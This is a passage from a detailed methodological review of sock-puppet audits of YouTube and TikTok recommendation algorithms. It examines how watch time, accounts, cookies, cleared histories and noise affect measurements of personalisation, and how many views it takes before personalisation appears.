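| 50% or 25% | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| 25% or 10% | −0.85 (−2.10 to 0.43) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.06) |
| Clicking a video or loading its link | 0.02 (−0.59 to 0.64) | 0.01 (−0.03 to 0.05) |
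| Logged-in account or cookies only | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| History cleared or kept | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) | −0.08 (−0.12 to −0.05) |

Of these changes, only clearing the history had a statistically significant effect, and none significantly altered the variety of channels. Chandio and colleagues conclude that auditors need not watch videos to the end, and that watching 10% of a video influences later recommendations as much as watching all of it.

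The experiments compared only neighbouring fractions of watch time, never 10% with 100%, so they do not establish a difference between those two. Results from separate experiments cannot replace a direct comparison. Profiles that watched half of each video received recommendations averaging 7.8 million views in one experiment and 12.1 million in another, even though their seeding videos, start video and watch time were the same. The figures for 10% and 100% also come from separate experiments, so any difference between them could have the same unknown cause.

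When the interval is wide, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence of equality. The interval for watching 50% compared with 25% extends to 1.53 million views. With the same start video, replacing the whole mainstream seeding set with a fringe one had an effect of 0.84 million views, although the choice of start video mattered more. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that halving the watch time matters more than changing everything the profile watched. The comparison of 100% with 50% is more informative because its interval stops at 0.28 million.

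This uncertainty arises mainly because each condition had only four trees. Two groups of four form 16 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each tree appears in four of them. Chandio and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the data a million times, which estimates the uncertainty but cannot reduce it. To show that two watch times are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference to ignore, perhaps 0.2 million views, and then use enough trees for the whole interval to fall below that limit.

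The experiment on clearing histories gives the conclusion some indirect support. Deleting a profile's history had an effect of 2.65 million views, so the design can detect the loss of a whole history. If YouTube had registered videos watched for 25% of their length but not those watched for 10%, the comparison between the two should have shown an effect of about that size, but its interval reaches only 0.43 million. The same argument applies to the other two comparisons. YouTube therefore probably took some account of videos that the profiles had watched for only 10% of their length, but whether it gave them as much weight as complete views is unknown.

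Chandio and colleagues suggest an explanation that would limit how far the finding applies. They cite reports that YouTube counts a view after about 30 seconds, or sometimes ten, and suspect that a similar threshold determines whether a video influences recommendations. Ten per cent of a five-minute video is 30 seconds, so for videos at least that long, all four watch times would pass the threshold and count equally. Ten per cent of a 90-second clip is nine seconds, which might not count. The study's profiles also turned off autoplay, skipped adverts and paused videos, which may have made the viewing look more deliberate.

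If the threshold exists, it would help to justify Haroon and colleagues' 30 seconds, though with no margin for error. An auditor could test for it by setting watch time in seconds rather than as a percentage, giving matched profiles 5, 15, 30 and 60 seconds of the same ten-minute videos and having another group watch them in full. Until someone runs such a test on YouTube, an auditor who wants to save time would be safer setting a minimum of about a minute than relying on 10%.

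The result for clicks addresses a narrower question, whether auditors can extract a video's link and load it directly instead of clicking. Many do this because programming a browser to find and click a video is slow and unreliable, but a visitor who never clicks might look like a bot and be treated differently. Chandio and colleagues found no sign of this, although their interval extends to 0.64 million views. The comparison also covers only how profiles opened recommended videos on YouTube in the early 2020s, and platforms keep changing how they detect bots.

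### Watching, liking and following on TikTok

Mosnar and colleagues reached a different conclusion about watch time on TikTok. In January and February 2025 they tested 17 scenarios, each with a pair of new accounts that ran at the same time, and repeated a few of them with fresh pairs. Each account scrolled through 250 videos in each of four runs. In one scenario both accounts behaved identically, to measure noise. In the others, one account differed from its control in a single respect: its location, how long it watched certain videos, which videos it liked, or whom it followed.

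Some of the accounts that tested watch time chose 25 random videos per run and watched them for longer than the rest. Others did the same with videos that had hashtags from a list about films, food, gaming, pets, comedy and relationships. The accounts that tested liking chose ten random videos per run, videos with the listed hashtags, or videos by 30 of the platform's most popular creators. Those that tested following chose five or ten random creators per run.

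Mosnar and colleagues ranked watching as the strongest signal and following as the second, and found that liking had an effect only when the account liked videos on consistent subjects. They based this mainly on hashtags, reasoning that if an action influences recommendations, the account's feed should become less like its control's. Between the first 125 videos and the last 125, similarity fell by 2.06% for accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer and by 1.35% for accounts that chose which videos to watch longer by hashtag. It did not fall for accounts that liked or followed. They still ranked following second because the feeds of accounts that followed changed over time.

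This is weak evidence for a ranking. Most scenarios had only one pair of accounts, and the changes are reported without margins of error. Random liking made the feeds 9.06% more alike, a much larger change than either of those attributed to watching. That increase is hard to explain except as noise or as TikTok testing popular videos on an account with no clear preferences.

The result reverses when personalisation is measured by the popularity of the recommended videos, with liking and following having a stronger effect than watching for longer. Earlier research suggests that videos in a feed become less popular as the feed becomes more personal, because the recommender selects more niche material. Average views fell by 67% among accounts that liked or followed at random, against 18% for their controls. Among accounts that watched random videos for longer, they fell by only 2%, against 38%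 for the controls. Mosnar and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of measure can change the findings completely.

The ranking may also depend on when the audit ends. Among accounts that liked videos by hashtag, the share of matching videos fell until about the thousandth video, then rose above the share for accounts that watched longer. An audit that stopped after four runs of 250 videos would therefore have found a higher share for the accounts that watched longer throughout. More fundamentally, TikTok's own data on most of the accounts did not include their likes and follows, so the recommender may never have used them.

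The evidence on duration is somewhat better. Accounts that watched each matching video four times received a clearly growing share of such videos. Watching a video twice had only a slightly larger effect than watching it once, and watching only part of it had little effect. Mosnar and colleagues take this to mean that longer viewing sends a stronger signal.

Their design allows another interpretation, because the time spent on the other videos also varied. Accounts that watched matching videos for 50% of their length watched the others for 25%, and accounts that watched matching videos twice watched the others once, so the ratio was two to one in both cases. Only the accounts that watched matching videos four times had a ratio of four to one, and only they showed a strong effect. TikTok may therefore respond to this ratio. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by comparing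 accounts with viewing times of 100% and 25% to accounts with viewing times of 400% and 100%, using the same hashtags for both.

The hashtag list was also very broad. Around 36% of the videos in the feeds contained at least one of its terms. A term counted even when it appeared inside a longer hashtag, so "cat" would match "education". A fairly large part of the measured interest could therefore have been accidental, which would tend to hide small effects.

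Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman had ranked the signals differently in 2022. According to Mosnar and colleagues, Boeker and Urman found following to be the strongest signal and longer viewing to be as strong as liking. They also found little benefit from watching more than about 75% of a video. TikTok may have changed in the three years between the audits. But Mosnar and colleagues also report that in some earlier experiments the accounts watched a smaller proportion of each video of interest than of other videos, which would have weakened or reversed the signal from watch time. It is therefore unclear whether the platform or the method explains the different rankings.

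### Why watch time may matter more on TikTok

On YouTube, people usually choose a video by its title and thumbnail, so opening it is a sign of interest. TikTok starts the next video as soon as the user scrolls, whether or not the user wants it. The first seconds of playback are therefore little evidence of interest, and the recommender has to rely on how long the user keeps watching. TikTok videos are also short enough to watch several times, which few people do with an hour-long lecture.

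The two sets of experiments also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chandio and colleagues never tested watch times above 100% of a video's length, and Mosnar and colleagues found little effect below that level either. Chandio and colleagues also had each profile watch every seeding video to the same percentage, which shows no preference among the videos, whether the percentage is 10% or 100%. Mosnar and colleagues varied watch time within a single account, which indicates to the platform that the user prefers some videos to others. YouTube might respond strongly to such differences, but an experiment with uniform watch times could not detect that response.

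In a TikTok audit, the time an account spends on unwanted videos is therefore part of its training, just as the time it spends on wanted ones is. Pecher and colleagues made the difference between the two about as large as possible, which should produce personalisation quickly if the platform is capable of it. But a real person's attention is rarely so consistent. The audit's accounts also liked and bookmarked every matching video they watched, so we cannot tell from the results whether watching, liking or bookmarking mattered.

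### Accounts, cookies and cleared histories

To build up a history for a profile, a platform has to recognise it through a logged-in account or through cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser and reads on later visits. Creating accounts in bulk is difficult because Google may demand a verifiable phone number or block automated attempts. Chandio and colleagues bought theirs through Google's business service for $8 a month each. At that price, Haroon and colleagues would have paid $800,000 a month for their 100,000 profiles. They used cookies instead, partly because so many accounts were impractical and partly because YouTube can personalise recommendations without an account.

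Chandio and colleagues compared four trees from new accounts with four from browsers that only kept their cookies. They found no significant difference and concluded that a browser with cookies is as good as an account. As with watch time, this conclusion is stronger than the data support, because the interval for views extends to 0.99 million, again more than the effect of changing the seeding set. Cookies are still a sensible choice for a large audit of YouTube, and a researcher who depends on them could also run a few dozen logged-in profiles as a check.

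The comparison also involved only new accounts. A real user's account may hold ten years of subscriptions, searches and activity on other Google services, which a new account or an empty browser lacks. Pecher and colleagues raise a similar concern about TikTok, whose recommender may experiment more with new accounts than with established ones. Matching a new account to a browser with cookies does not make either resemble a typical user.

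An account's state also includes details such as age, gender and location. Papadamou and colleagues registered all three of their Google accounts as 30-year-old women, so that only the watch histories would differ. Location can have a large effect. Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok feeds by the proportion of hashtags that videos had in common, and most feeds from different countries were only about a tenth as similar to each other as feeds from within the United States. Language explains some of this difference, since French and English hashtags seldom match. On a looser measure that required only one matching hashtag or part of one, similarity was about 65% between countries and 80–90% within the United States.

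Auditors who cannot use a new account for every run sometimes reuse an old one after deleting its history. Deletion removes much of the history's influence. Chandio and colleagues seeded two groups of logged-in profiles and deleted one group's history before collecting recommendations. Recommendations to the cleared profiles averaged 12.3 million views, compared with 8.5 million for the profiles that kept their history. The subjects recommended to the two groups also differed.

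Chandio and colleagues did not compare cleared accounts with accounts that had never watched anything, so their study does not show whether clearing removes all the effects of the watch history, and they do not call a cleared account equivalent to a new one. They still consider reuse viable for audits that measure the popularity and subject matter of recommendations. The risk depends on the order of the runs. If an account is left-leaning in its first run and right-leaning in its second, any remaining trace of the first history will make the two viewpoints look more alike than they are. Assigning the order at random, and keeping some accounts that are used only once, would reveal this problem.

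Papadamou and colleagues deleted activity more selectively. After each repetition they removed only the activity since seeding had ended, which is a good way to keep videos watched during one measurement from influencing the next. They also relied on deletion when they looked for the smallest effective number of videos, using one account that watched a little more on each attempt. If YouTube retained anything from the earlier attempts, the account's history included more viewing than they counted.

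### News read outside YouTube

A profile's history may include activity outside the platform. Many news sites include Google software, such as Google Analytics or embedded YouTube videos, and Google states in its privacy policy that it may use data from these sites to personalise recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, published in March 2026, tests whether reading the news changes what YouTube shows on its homepage.

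The researchers used 100 profiles, none of them logged in. Each profile watched its initial sports video, and the researchers then recorded its homepage as a baseline. Over the next five days, most profiles visited 20 news articles a day, spent up to a minute on each and then returned to YouTube. Depending on the group, the articles came from extreme-left, left, right or extreme-right outlets, or were ones that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had labelled as misinformation. A control group read no articles. The researchers ran the experiment both in Chrome, which allowed Google's trackers to work, and in Brave, which blocks them.

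So far they have measured only how closely the recommended videos resemble claims that PolitiFact has rated false. They converted the text of each video and each claim into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome after the profiles had read the news, but did not rise in Brave.

The contrast between browsers suggests that tracking has some effect, but the increase is tiny and is reported without a margin of error. It also reflects topic more than stance, because a video correcting a false claim about vaccines uses much the same words as a video repeating it. The preliminary results do not separate the groups, so the increase might only mean that people who read news receive more news videos. The researchers have not yet measured political slant, so it is still unknown whether reading conservative articles makes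 the homepage more conservative.

Haroon and colleagues assumed that only watch history influenced their profiles' homepages, because the profiles were not logged in. That assumption is reasonable for browsers that visit only YouTube. It is less safe for Lahsaini and colleagues' profiles, which visited websites on their themes as well as watching videos, so either activity could have changed their recommendations.

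## What it means for personalisation to have appeared

Auditors often report how many videos a profile had to watch before its recommendations became personal. Depending on the audit, the number may refer to any of four events:

- Change: the profile's recommendations differ from those it received earlier.
- Difference: they differ from those that a control profile receives at the same time.
- Match: they include more videos with the viewpoint of the watch history than they otherwise would.
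- Stability: they stop changing, although the profile keeps watching.

### One profile, four answers

In a hypothetical audit with invented figures, one profile watches only videos claiming the earth is flat, while its control watches cooking videos. Researchers record ten homepage recommendations for each. Two identical profiles typically differ in about three of the ten, as do two visits by the same profile, so the noise level is three videos.

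| Videos watched | Not on the profile's first homepage | Not on the control's homepage | Claiming the earth is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 30 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

An auditor could truthfully report that personalisation appeared after 3, 6, 12 or 30 views, depending on the definition. After three views, the profile's homepage has changed by more than noise, but the control's has changed in the same way, because a football tournament has begun and YouTube is recommending highlights to everyone. After six, the profile gets documentaries about space that the control does not. YouTube recommends these because of the profile's history, but none of them promotes the idea that the earth is flat. Videos that do first appear after 12 views, and their number stays at five from 30 views onwards.

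On a real platform the four events may come close together. In *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023) had profiles watch videos from children's channels and recorded the homepage after each one. The share of children's videos rose sharply within three views and then hardly changed. Control profiles that watched random videos from their homepages had a stable mix from the start, so stability alone is not a sign of personalisation.

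A change in recommendations is also weak evidence of personalisation by itself, because new uploads and news events alter everyone's recommendations. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* recorded each profile's homepage before and after the profile visited news articles. That comparison alone could not separate the effect of the articles from the effect of other changes in the meantime.

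In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) looked for both a change in the feed and a match with the account's interests. They ran accounts interested in gaming, food or both, and coded each video in an account's feed as one if it matched those interests and zero if it didn't. They then used change-point detection, a statistical method for finding where the behaviour of a series shifts, to locate the point at which matching videos became much more common. They call this point the onset of amplification. It is measured in videos shown, including those the account skipped after a few seconds, so it is not directly comparable with a number of videos watched.

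Baumann and colleagues also wanted to run accounts with no interests, but TikTok removed them, so they used the share of gaming videos in the food accounts' feeds as a baseline for gaming, and the reverse for food. This is a sensible substitute for judging how strongly TikTok responded by the end. But they estimated the onset from each account's own feed alone, where a sudden craze for a new game could produce a jump similar to personalisation. Running the same change-point method on the gaming videos in the food accounts' feeds would show how often it finds an onset in accounts with no interest in gaming.

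To establish a match, researchers need to know how many matching videos a profile would have received anyway. Kaplan and colleagues ran a baseline account on TikTok that skipped every video. Of the 200 videos in its feed, 17 were about cooking and three were about sports betting. Three cooking videos in a trained profile's first 40 would therefore be unremarkable, but three on sports betting would be a fairly strong sign of personalisation.

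Some auditors check for a match before the main measurement. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* first trained its accounts, then inspected the recommended videos to see whether they matched each account's politics, and only then collected comments. Without this check, an auditor could mistake a failure to train the accounts for a lack of personalisation in the comments. But if an auditor discards the accounts that fail the check, the remaining ones will make the platform look more responsive than it is.

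### Where the figure of 22 comes from

Several later audits rely on the finding by Papadamou and colleagues that YouTube needs 22 videos to learn a viewer's interests. Lahsaini and colleagues describe it as a required minimum, and Chandio and colleagues raised it to 32 to be safe. The procedure behind the figure has four steps:

1. The researchers opened a new Google account and chose a reference video at random from COVID-19 videos that they had classed as pseudoscience. They recorded the top ten recommendations beside it.
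2. They made a list of 100 other COVID-19 pseudoscience videos, also chosen at random and none longer than five minutes.
3. The account watched one video from the list and then returned to the reference video, where the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations again.
4. They compared these ten with all the recommendations they had previously collected beside the reference video. If all ten had appeared before, they stopped. Otherwise they added the new ones to the collection and repeated step 3 with the next video.

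The comparison used the overlap coefficient, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the size of the smaller set. The smaller set never has more than the ten latest recommendations, so the coefficient is the proportion of those ten that had appeared before. It reached 1 after the account had watched 22 videos.

The figure therefore comes from one run with one account and one reference video. Papadamou's doctoral thesis, *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021), presents the same experiment, so it is not a second measurement.

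For their main audit, Papadamou and colleagues had each profile watch 100 videos rather than 22, using the most popular ones in their labelled collection. One account watched science videos, one watched pseudoscience and one watched both. The researchers compared these accounts with a browser that had no account and no watch history.

In December 2020 they loaded each profile's homepage 50 times, ten minutes apart, and examined the top 30 videos. They also ran searches on COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat earth, and followed trails of recommendations from the results. A classifier flagged possible pseudoscience, and the paper's first author checked every flagged video by hand. The table gives pseudoscience as a percentage of the distinct videos each profile encountered.

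| Surface | Pseudoscience history | Mixed history | Science history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 9.8% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Search results | 10.9% | 10.3% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Trails of recommendations | 3.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

On the homepage, pseudoscience was about five times as common for the profile with a pseudoscience history as for the browser with none, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that a history of 100 videos can affect what YouTube recommends. But more than 90% of the different videos on that profile's homepage were not pseudoscience, so personalisation can be detectable even when most recommendations don't match the viewing history.

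In search, the apparent effect of a profile's history depends on what the profile is compared with. The pseudoscience profile got only slightly more pseudoscience in its results than the browser with no history, but considerably more than the science profile. Most of the gap between the two trained profiles came from the science profile getting less than the browser did. An auditor who had compared only the two trained profiles might have concluded that a history of pseudoscience leads to much more of it in search.

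These results do not confirm the figure of 22. Papadamou and colleagues did not measure the homepage after 10, 22 or 50 videos, so the difference they found after 100 could have appeared at any point before that. It might also have appeared after a different number of videos on each surface. They obtained the figure of 22 from the recommendations beside a single video, whereas the largest difference in the main audit was on the homepage.

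### Why recommendations can stop changing without personalisation

The main audit compares profiles with different histories, but the procedure that produced the figure of 22 has no control. If a second new account had watched cooking videos and returned to the same reference video after each one, the procedure might also have stopped after about 22 videos.

The stopping rule also becomes easier to satisfy as the experiment continues, because the collection of past recommendations can only grow. By the 22nd view it could contain up to 220 videos. The latest ten recommendations could satisfy the rule by repeating one video from each of ten different earlier lists, even if they shared none with the previous ten.

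A simple calculation, original to this reference, shows how the rule behaves when there is no personalisation. Suppose a recommender ignores watch history and fills the ten places beside the reference video at random from a pool of 100. The chance that a given video is absent from one list of ten is 0.9. When the researchers check the list after view *k*, they have already collected *k* earlier lists, including the one from before the first view. The chance that the video appeared in at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^*k*. For all ten videos, treating them as independent, this gives:

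chance of stopping at view *k* = (1 − 0.9^*k*)^10

At view 18, for example, each video has an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of having appeared before, so the chance that all ten have is 0.85^10, or about 20%. The proportion of runs still going is the product of the chances of not stopping at each view so far.

| View | Chance of stopping at this view, if the run gets that far | Runs that have stopped by this view |
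|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% |
| 14 | 7% | 20% |
| 18 | 20% | 58% |
| 22 | 35% | 90% |

Half of all runs stop by about view 18, although the recommender has learned nothing about the account. About 80% of runs stop between views 13 and 22, so even if the procedure measured the right thing, one run would give only a rough idea of the typical result.

The result depends heavily on the size of the pool. By the same reasoning, half of all runs stop by about view 5 if the pool contains 24 videos, and by about view 32 if it contains 200. The rule could therefore produce different results for two reference videos simply because YouTube has more related videos to show beside one of them.

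YouTube's recommendations have come from something like a pool, though they are not random draws from a fixed one. Roth, Mazières and colleagues (2020) studied the unpersonalised suggestions beside individual videos in *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations*. Their preprint, *Tubes & Bubbles (2020)*, reports that repeated requests for the same video mostly returned a stable core of 20 to 30 suggestions, averaging 23.6. They needed at least 20 requests to identify this core reliably.

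A larger number of suggestions appeared only briefly alongside the core. These would prolong Papadamou and colleagues' procedure, since a single new video in the top ten is enough to keep it going. A small core surrounded by changing suggestions could plausibly make the procedure stop at 22, but so could many other patterns.

The rule cannot distinguish a recommender that has learned a viewer's interests from one that has run out of new videos to suggest. YouTube may still have needed about 22 videos to learn the account's interests.

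The rule can fail in the other direction too. If YouTube responded to every pseudoscience video by recommending another that the account had not seen, personalisation would be obvious from the first few lists, but the procedure would never stop. If YouTube ignored history and always showed the same ten suggestions, the procedure would stop after one view.

By the end, the account had opened the reference video 23 times and each of the others once, and the published procedure includes no step for deleting those visits. The recommendations may have settled because the account kept opening the same video. Chandio and colleagues found that the latest video has a particularly strong influence on what YouTube suggests next, so the list beside a fixed reference video is a poor measure of the effect of earlier viewing.

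A simple test would help to show whether the figure depends on watching pseudoscience. Researchers could open some new accounts that only reload the reference video, and others that watch cooking videos between reloads. The figure would depend at least partly on the pseudoscience if both groups usually stopped much later than accounts that watched it, but not if all three groups stopped at about the same point.

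### Measuring the noise

Researchers who study search engines developed a way to separate personalisation from noise by running one condition twice. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) used this method to test whether gender affects search results. They created accounts registered as male, female and other, plus a second female account, and ran the same searches from each at the same times. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so only a larger difference between the male and female accounts could count as personalisation.

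*Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation (2021)* applied the same rule to Amazon by giving each control account an identical twin. Mosnar and colleagues did the same on TikTok with their pairs of identically behaving accounts. They measured the proportion of videos that the two accounts in a pair did not share, and a real effect had to exceed that level.

The amount of noise depends on what researchers compare. In one test, Hannák and colleagues ran identical Google searches in two browsers. They compared the links with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of links two lists share by the number of distinct links across both. The average was 0.998, so the two browsers received almost exactly the same links. The order was less consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. An auditor who compared only the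 order, without a duplicate, could have mistaken the differences in order for personalisation.

A difference larger than noise does not show that watch or search history caused it. Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and compared their search results with those of new accounts. The users' results differed from the new accounts' results 11.7 percentage points more often than the new accounts' results differed from each other. But when the researchers created accounts that varied in age, gender, browser, search history and other features, only being logged in and the computer's location had a measurable effect. Real users differ from new accounts in many ways at once, and history was apparently not the important difference for Google's search results in 2012 and 2013.

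Le Merrer and colleagues used noise to set a threshold for when a YouTube profile has left what they call the mainstream. They collected the homepages of many new profiles, calculated an average homepage, and measured how much individual homepages usually differed from it. They counted a profile as having left the mainstream when its recommendations were less similar to the average than the threshold allowed. This method properly accounts for the variation among profiles with no history.

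However, the threshold does not measure viewpoint. In one experiment, profiles opened a video and then followed YouTube's autoplay suggestions. About 45% of those that started on The Golden One, a channel earlier researchers had classed as alt-right, had left the mainstream after two videos, a lower proportion than among profiles that started on random videos from the homepage. Watching almost anything can make a homepage less like a new user's, so the relevant comparison is with a profile that has watched the same amount of something else.

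### Comparing groups instead of pairs

A single duplicate gives only one estimate of the noise, which might by chance be unusually low or high. Chandio and colleagues therefore compared groups of identical profiles. Their basic unit was a tree of recommendations, but the method works equally well for homepages or feeds. Let *t* and *t′* be two trained profiles, *c* and *c′* two controls, and *d* a measure of how much two sets of recommendations differ. With groups of equal size, the calculation is:

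within = ½ [mean *d*(*t*, *t′*) + mean *d*(*c*, *c′*)]

across = mean *d*(*t*, *c*)

effect = across − within

The within-group figure is the noise, and subtracting it leaves an estimate of the watch history's effect.

Using both groups to estimate the noise is important because personalisation can change how much profiles vary. Suppose each control receives ten videos at random from a pool of 20, while every trained profile receives the same ten videos from that pool. The watch history has made a difference by turning a random selection into a fixed one. On average, two controls differ in five videos, and a trained profile also differs from a control in five, so the effect is zero if the noise is estimated from the controls alone. But two trained profiles do not differ at all, so the average noise across the two groups is 2.5 and the effect is 2.5.

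The distances should be absolute, so that a difference of two million views counts the same in either direction. Chandio and colleagues' printed formula for popularity uses signed differences. Applying it literally to all ordered pairs would make the within-group differences cancel out, so the noise would always be zero.

Researchers can test whether an effect is larger than chance would produce by resampling the data, as Chandio and colleagues did. They can also shuffle the labels "trained" and "control" among the profiles many times and count how often the shuffled groups produce an effect at least as large as the real one. Either way, they should resample or shuffle whole profiles, because the recommendations on one homepage are not independent of each other.

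### Finding the onset

Onset is the smallest dose at which a trained profile's recommendations differ from a control's by more than noise. In the formula, this is the first dose at which differences across groups reliably exceed differences within them. To find it, researchers need to repeat the group comparison at several doses, which medical researchers would call a dose-response design.

For YouTube's homepage, the doses might be 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 videos, after one neutral video to make recommendations appear. At each dose, one group of profiles watches flat-earth videos, and a control group watches the same number of cooking videos of similar length and popularity. Within each group, every profile watches the same videos in the same order. If the histories varied, the within-group figure would include the effect of those differences as well as noise. Repeating the experiment with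 other sets of videos would show whether the result depends on the videos chosen.

All profiles should finish watching at the same time, so the ones with larger doses have to start earlier. Researchers then record every homepage at once, so that new uploads affect all doses equally.

Each profile supplies only one measurement, because measuring it might influence later recommendations. A profile measured after 2 videos therefore does not go on to watch 5. Hannák and colleagues observed such an effect on Google, where a search for "hawaii" affected the results of a search for a clothing shop immediately afterwards. The effect disappeared after about ten minutes, so they left 11 minutes between searches. Viewing history can last much longer, so waiting may not be enough. *Empire Amplifier* used each of its YouTube profiles only once for the same reason.

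Such carry-over cannot create a difference between groups if it affects every account equally, but it can hide one. Some auditors argue, as in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, that equal carry-over does not matter. However, a cooking profile that had to open a COVID-19 pseudoscience video after every recipe would soon have a substantial history of pseudoscience too, which would make it a poor control.

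With six doses and eight profiles in each of two groups, using separate profiles for every dose requires 96 profiles, compared with 16 if researchers measure the same ones repeatedly. Looking at a homepage probably disturbs a profile less than opening a video does, so measuring homepages repeatedly is a reasonable way to use fewer profiles. Researchers could check whether the repeated visits affected the result by taking a few profiles straight to 40 videos without any earlier measurement.

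The profiles with a dose of 0 are a check on the method. The two groups have the same watch history at that point, so a clear difference between them would have to come from something else, such as the server that handles their requests.

Testing several doses increases the risk of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist, the chance of at least one false alarm across the five doses above zero is about 23%. Requiring the difference to appear at two neighbouring doses reduces this to about 1%. The tests can only place the onset of personalisation within a range. If the groups differ after 10 and 20 videos but not after 5, the onset is probably between 6 and 10 videos.

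The same recommendations can show when the feed begins to match the viewpoint. Researchers compare how many videos on each homepage claim the earth is flat, rather than how many videos the homepages share. They also need a second control group that watches videos debunking the idea, because YouTube may detect an interest in the shape of the earth well before it detects which side the viewer is on. The flat-earth profiles would then differ from the cooking profiles after a small number of views, but from the debunking profiles only after a larger number.

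An onset found in this way depends on the audit as well as the platform. A larger audit can detect a smaller difference, so it tends to find an earlier onset even if YouTube behaves the same way. Researchers can reduce this problem by deciding in advance how large a difference matters, for example one video in ten, and by reporting the estimated effect and its margin of error at every dose.

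## How many views it took in published audits

Few audits have measured how many videos a profile must watch before its recommendations change. Most researchers fixed the number in advance and then checked whether the recommendations had changed. The table covers the audits of this kind described so far and adds some of TikTok. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) compared the feeds of paired accounts. *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022) tried to repeat a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of accounts as Democrats or Republicans.

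In the last column, "measured" means the researchers recorded recommendations as the views added up, and "chosen" means they set the number of views beforehand.

| Audit | Published | Surface | Seeding videos | What the researchers tracked | When they saw a shift | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papadamou and colleagues, trial run | 2020 | YouTube sidebar | up to 22 | repeats of earlier recommendations | no new videos after 22 | measured, in one run |
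| Papadamou and colleagues, main audit | 2020 | YouTube homepage, search, sidebar | 100 | share of pseudoscience | by 100 | chosen |
| Haroon and colleagues | 2022 | YouTube homepage, sidebar | 100 | slant | by 100 | chosen, citing Papadamou and colleagues |
| Le Merrer and colleagues | 2023 | YouTube homepage | counted one by one | share of children's videos | within 3 | measured |
| Chandio and colleagues | 2024 | YouTube sidebar | 32 | popularity, channels, text | by 32 | raised from 22 |
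| *Empire Amplifier* | 2026 | YouTube homepage, sidebar | 10 | language | by 10 | chosen, raised from 3 |
| Wall Street Journal | 2021 | TikTok feed | none | share of videos about depression | by 224 videos shown | measured, one account |
| Boeker and Urman | 2022 | TikTok feed | none | difference between paired feeds | gradual trend over about 1,800 posts | no threshold estimated |
| Aarne | 2022 | TikTok feed | none or 20 | share of videos with matching tags | no clear shift in up to about 10,000 videos shown | measured |
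| Mosnar and colleagues | 2025 | TikTok feed | none | share of videos with matching hashtags | for liking, a fall until about 1,000 videos shown, then a rise | measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2025 | TikTok feed | up to 400 | share of political videos | immediately after seeding | chosen |
| Pecher and colleagues | 2026 | TikTok feed | 25 per interest | share of videos on the topic | politics: soon after the first day; climate change: never | chosen after preliminary tests |

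When an audit sets the number of training views in advance, its result gives only an upper limit on how many are needed. Haroon and colleagues' profiles received matching recommendations after 100 videos, but they might have received them after five. Both their 100 and Chandio and colleagues' 32 trace back to the figure of 22, and neither audit tested whether a smaller number would be enough.

### YouTube: an empty homepage and a fading history

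For a new browser that is not logged in, the minimum useful number of views on YouTube may be one. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* found that the homepage stayed empty until a profile had watched something, so an auditor cannot record what it recommends to someone with no history. The opening video also becomes part of every profile's history. Le Merrer and colleagues found that three views can change a homepage. If a profile opens with a sports video and then watches three others, the sports video makes up a quarter of its history and could noticeably dilute it.

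The YouTube homepage has not always been empty in new browsers. For *Empire Amplifier*, researchers in Kyrgyzstan opened the homepage in 464 new browsers, half in the capital and half in a village, and recorded the top six recommendations each time. They had compiled the search terms for another part of the audit in May 2023, so YouTube may have changed the homepage since then. The country or the browser's settings could also explain the difference.

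In the same audit, other profiles watched ten videos for about five minutes each. Earlier work had found strong effects after three videos, but the researchers chose ten because nobody had tested the method in Kyrgyzstan. Each profile watched videos for children or for adults, in Kyrgyz or Russian. It then took eight browsing steps, each time following a recommendation or returning to the homepage, and the researchers noted the languages of the top six recommendations.

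At the eighth step, profiles that had watched Russian children's videos still received mostly Russian recommendations, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults still received mostly Kyrgyz ones. Among recommendations to profiles that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz was the most common language at the first step, but by the eighth, English videos and videos without words were both more common.

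Ten videos were therefore enough to produce a match in every case described here, but not always enough to sustain it. An auditor who looked only at the last step would have concluded that ten Kyrgyz cartoons were too few. Two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of suitable videos, so YouTube had not run out of them. But it probably had many more children's videos in Russian and English, and each one that a profile followed while browsing would have been added to that profile's history.

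### TikTok accounts that start from nothing

Many TikTok audits have no separate seeding phase. The account starts with an ordinary feed, responds to videos that match its assigned interest, and trains the recommender as it scrolls. Researchers can count the videos it has been shown, but most of them may be unrelated to that interest.

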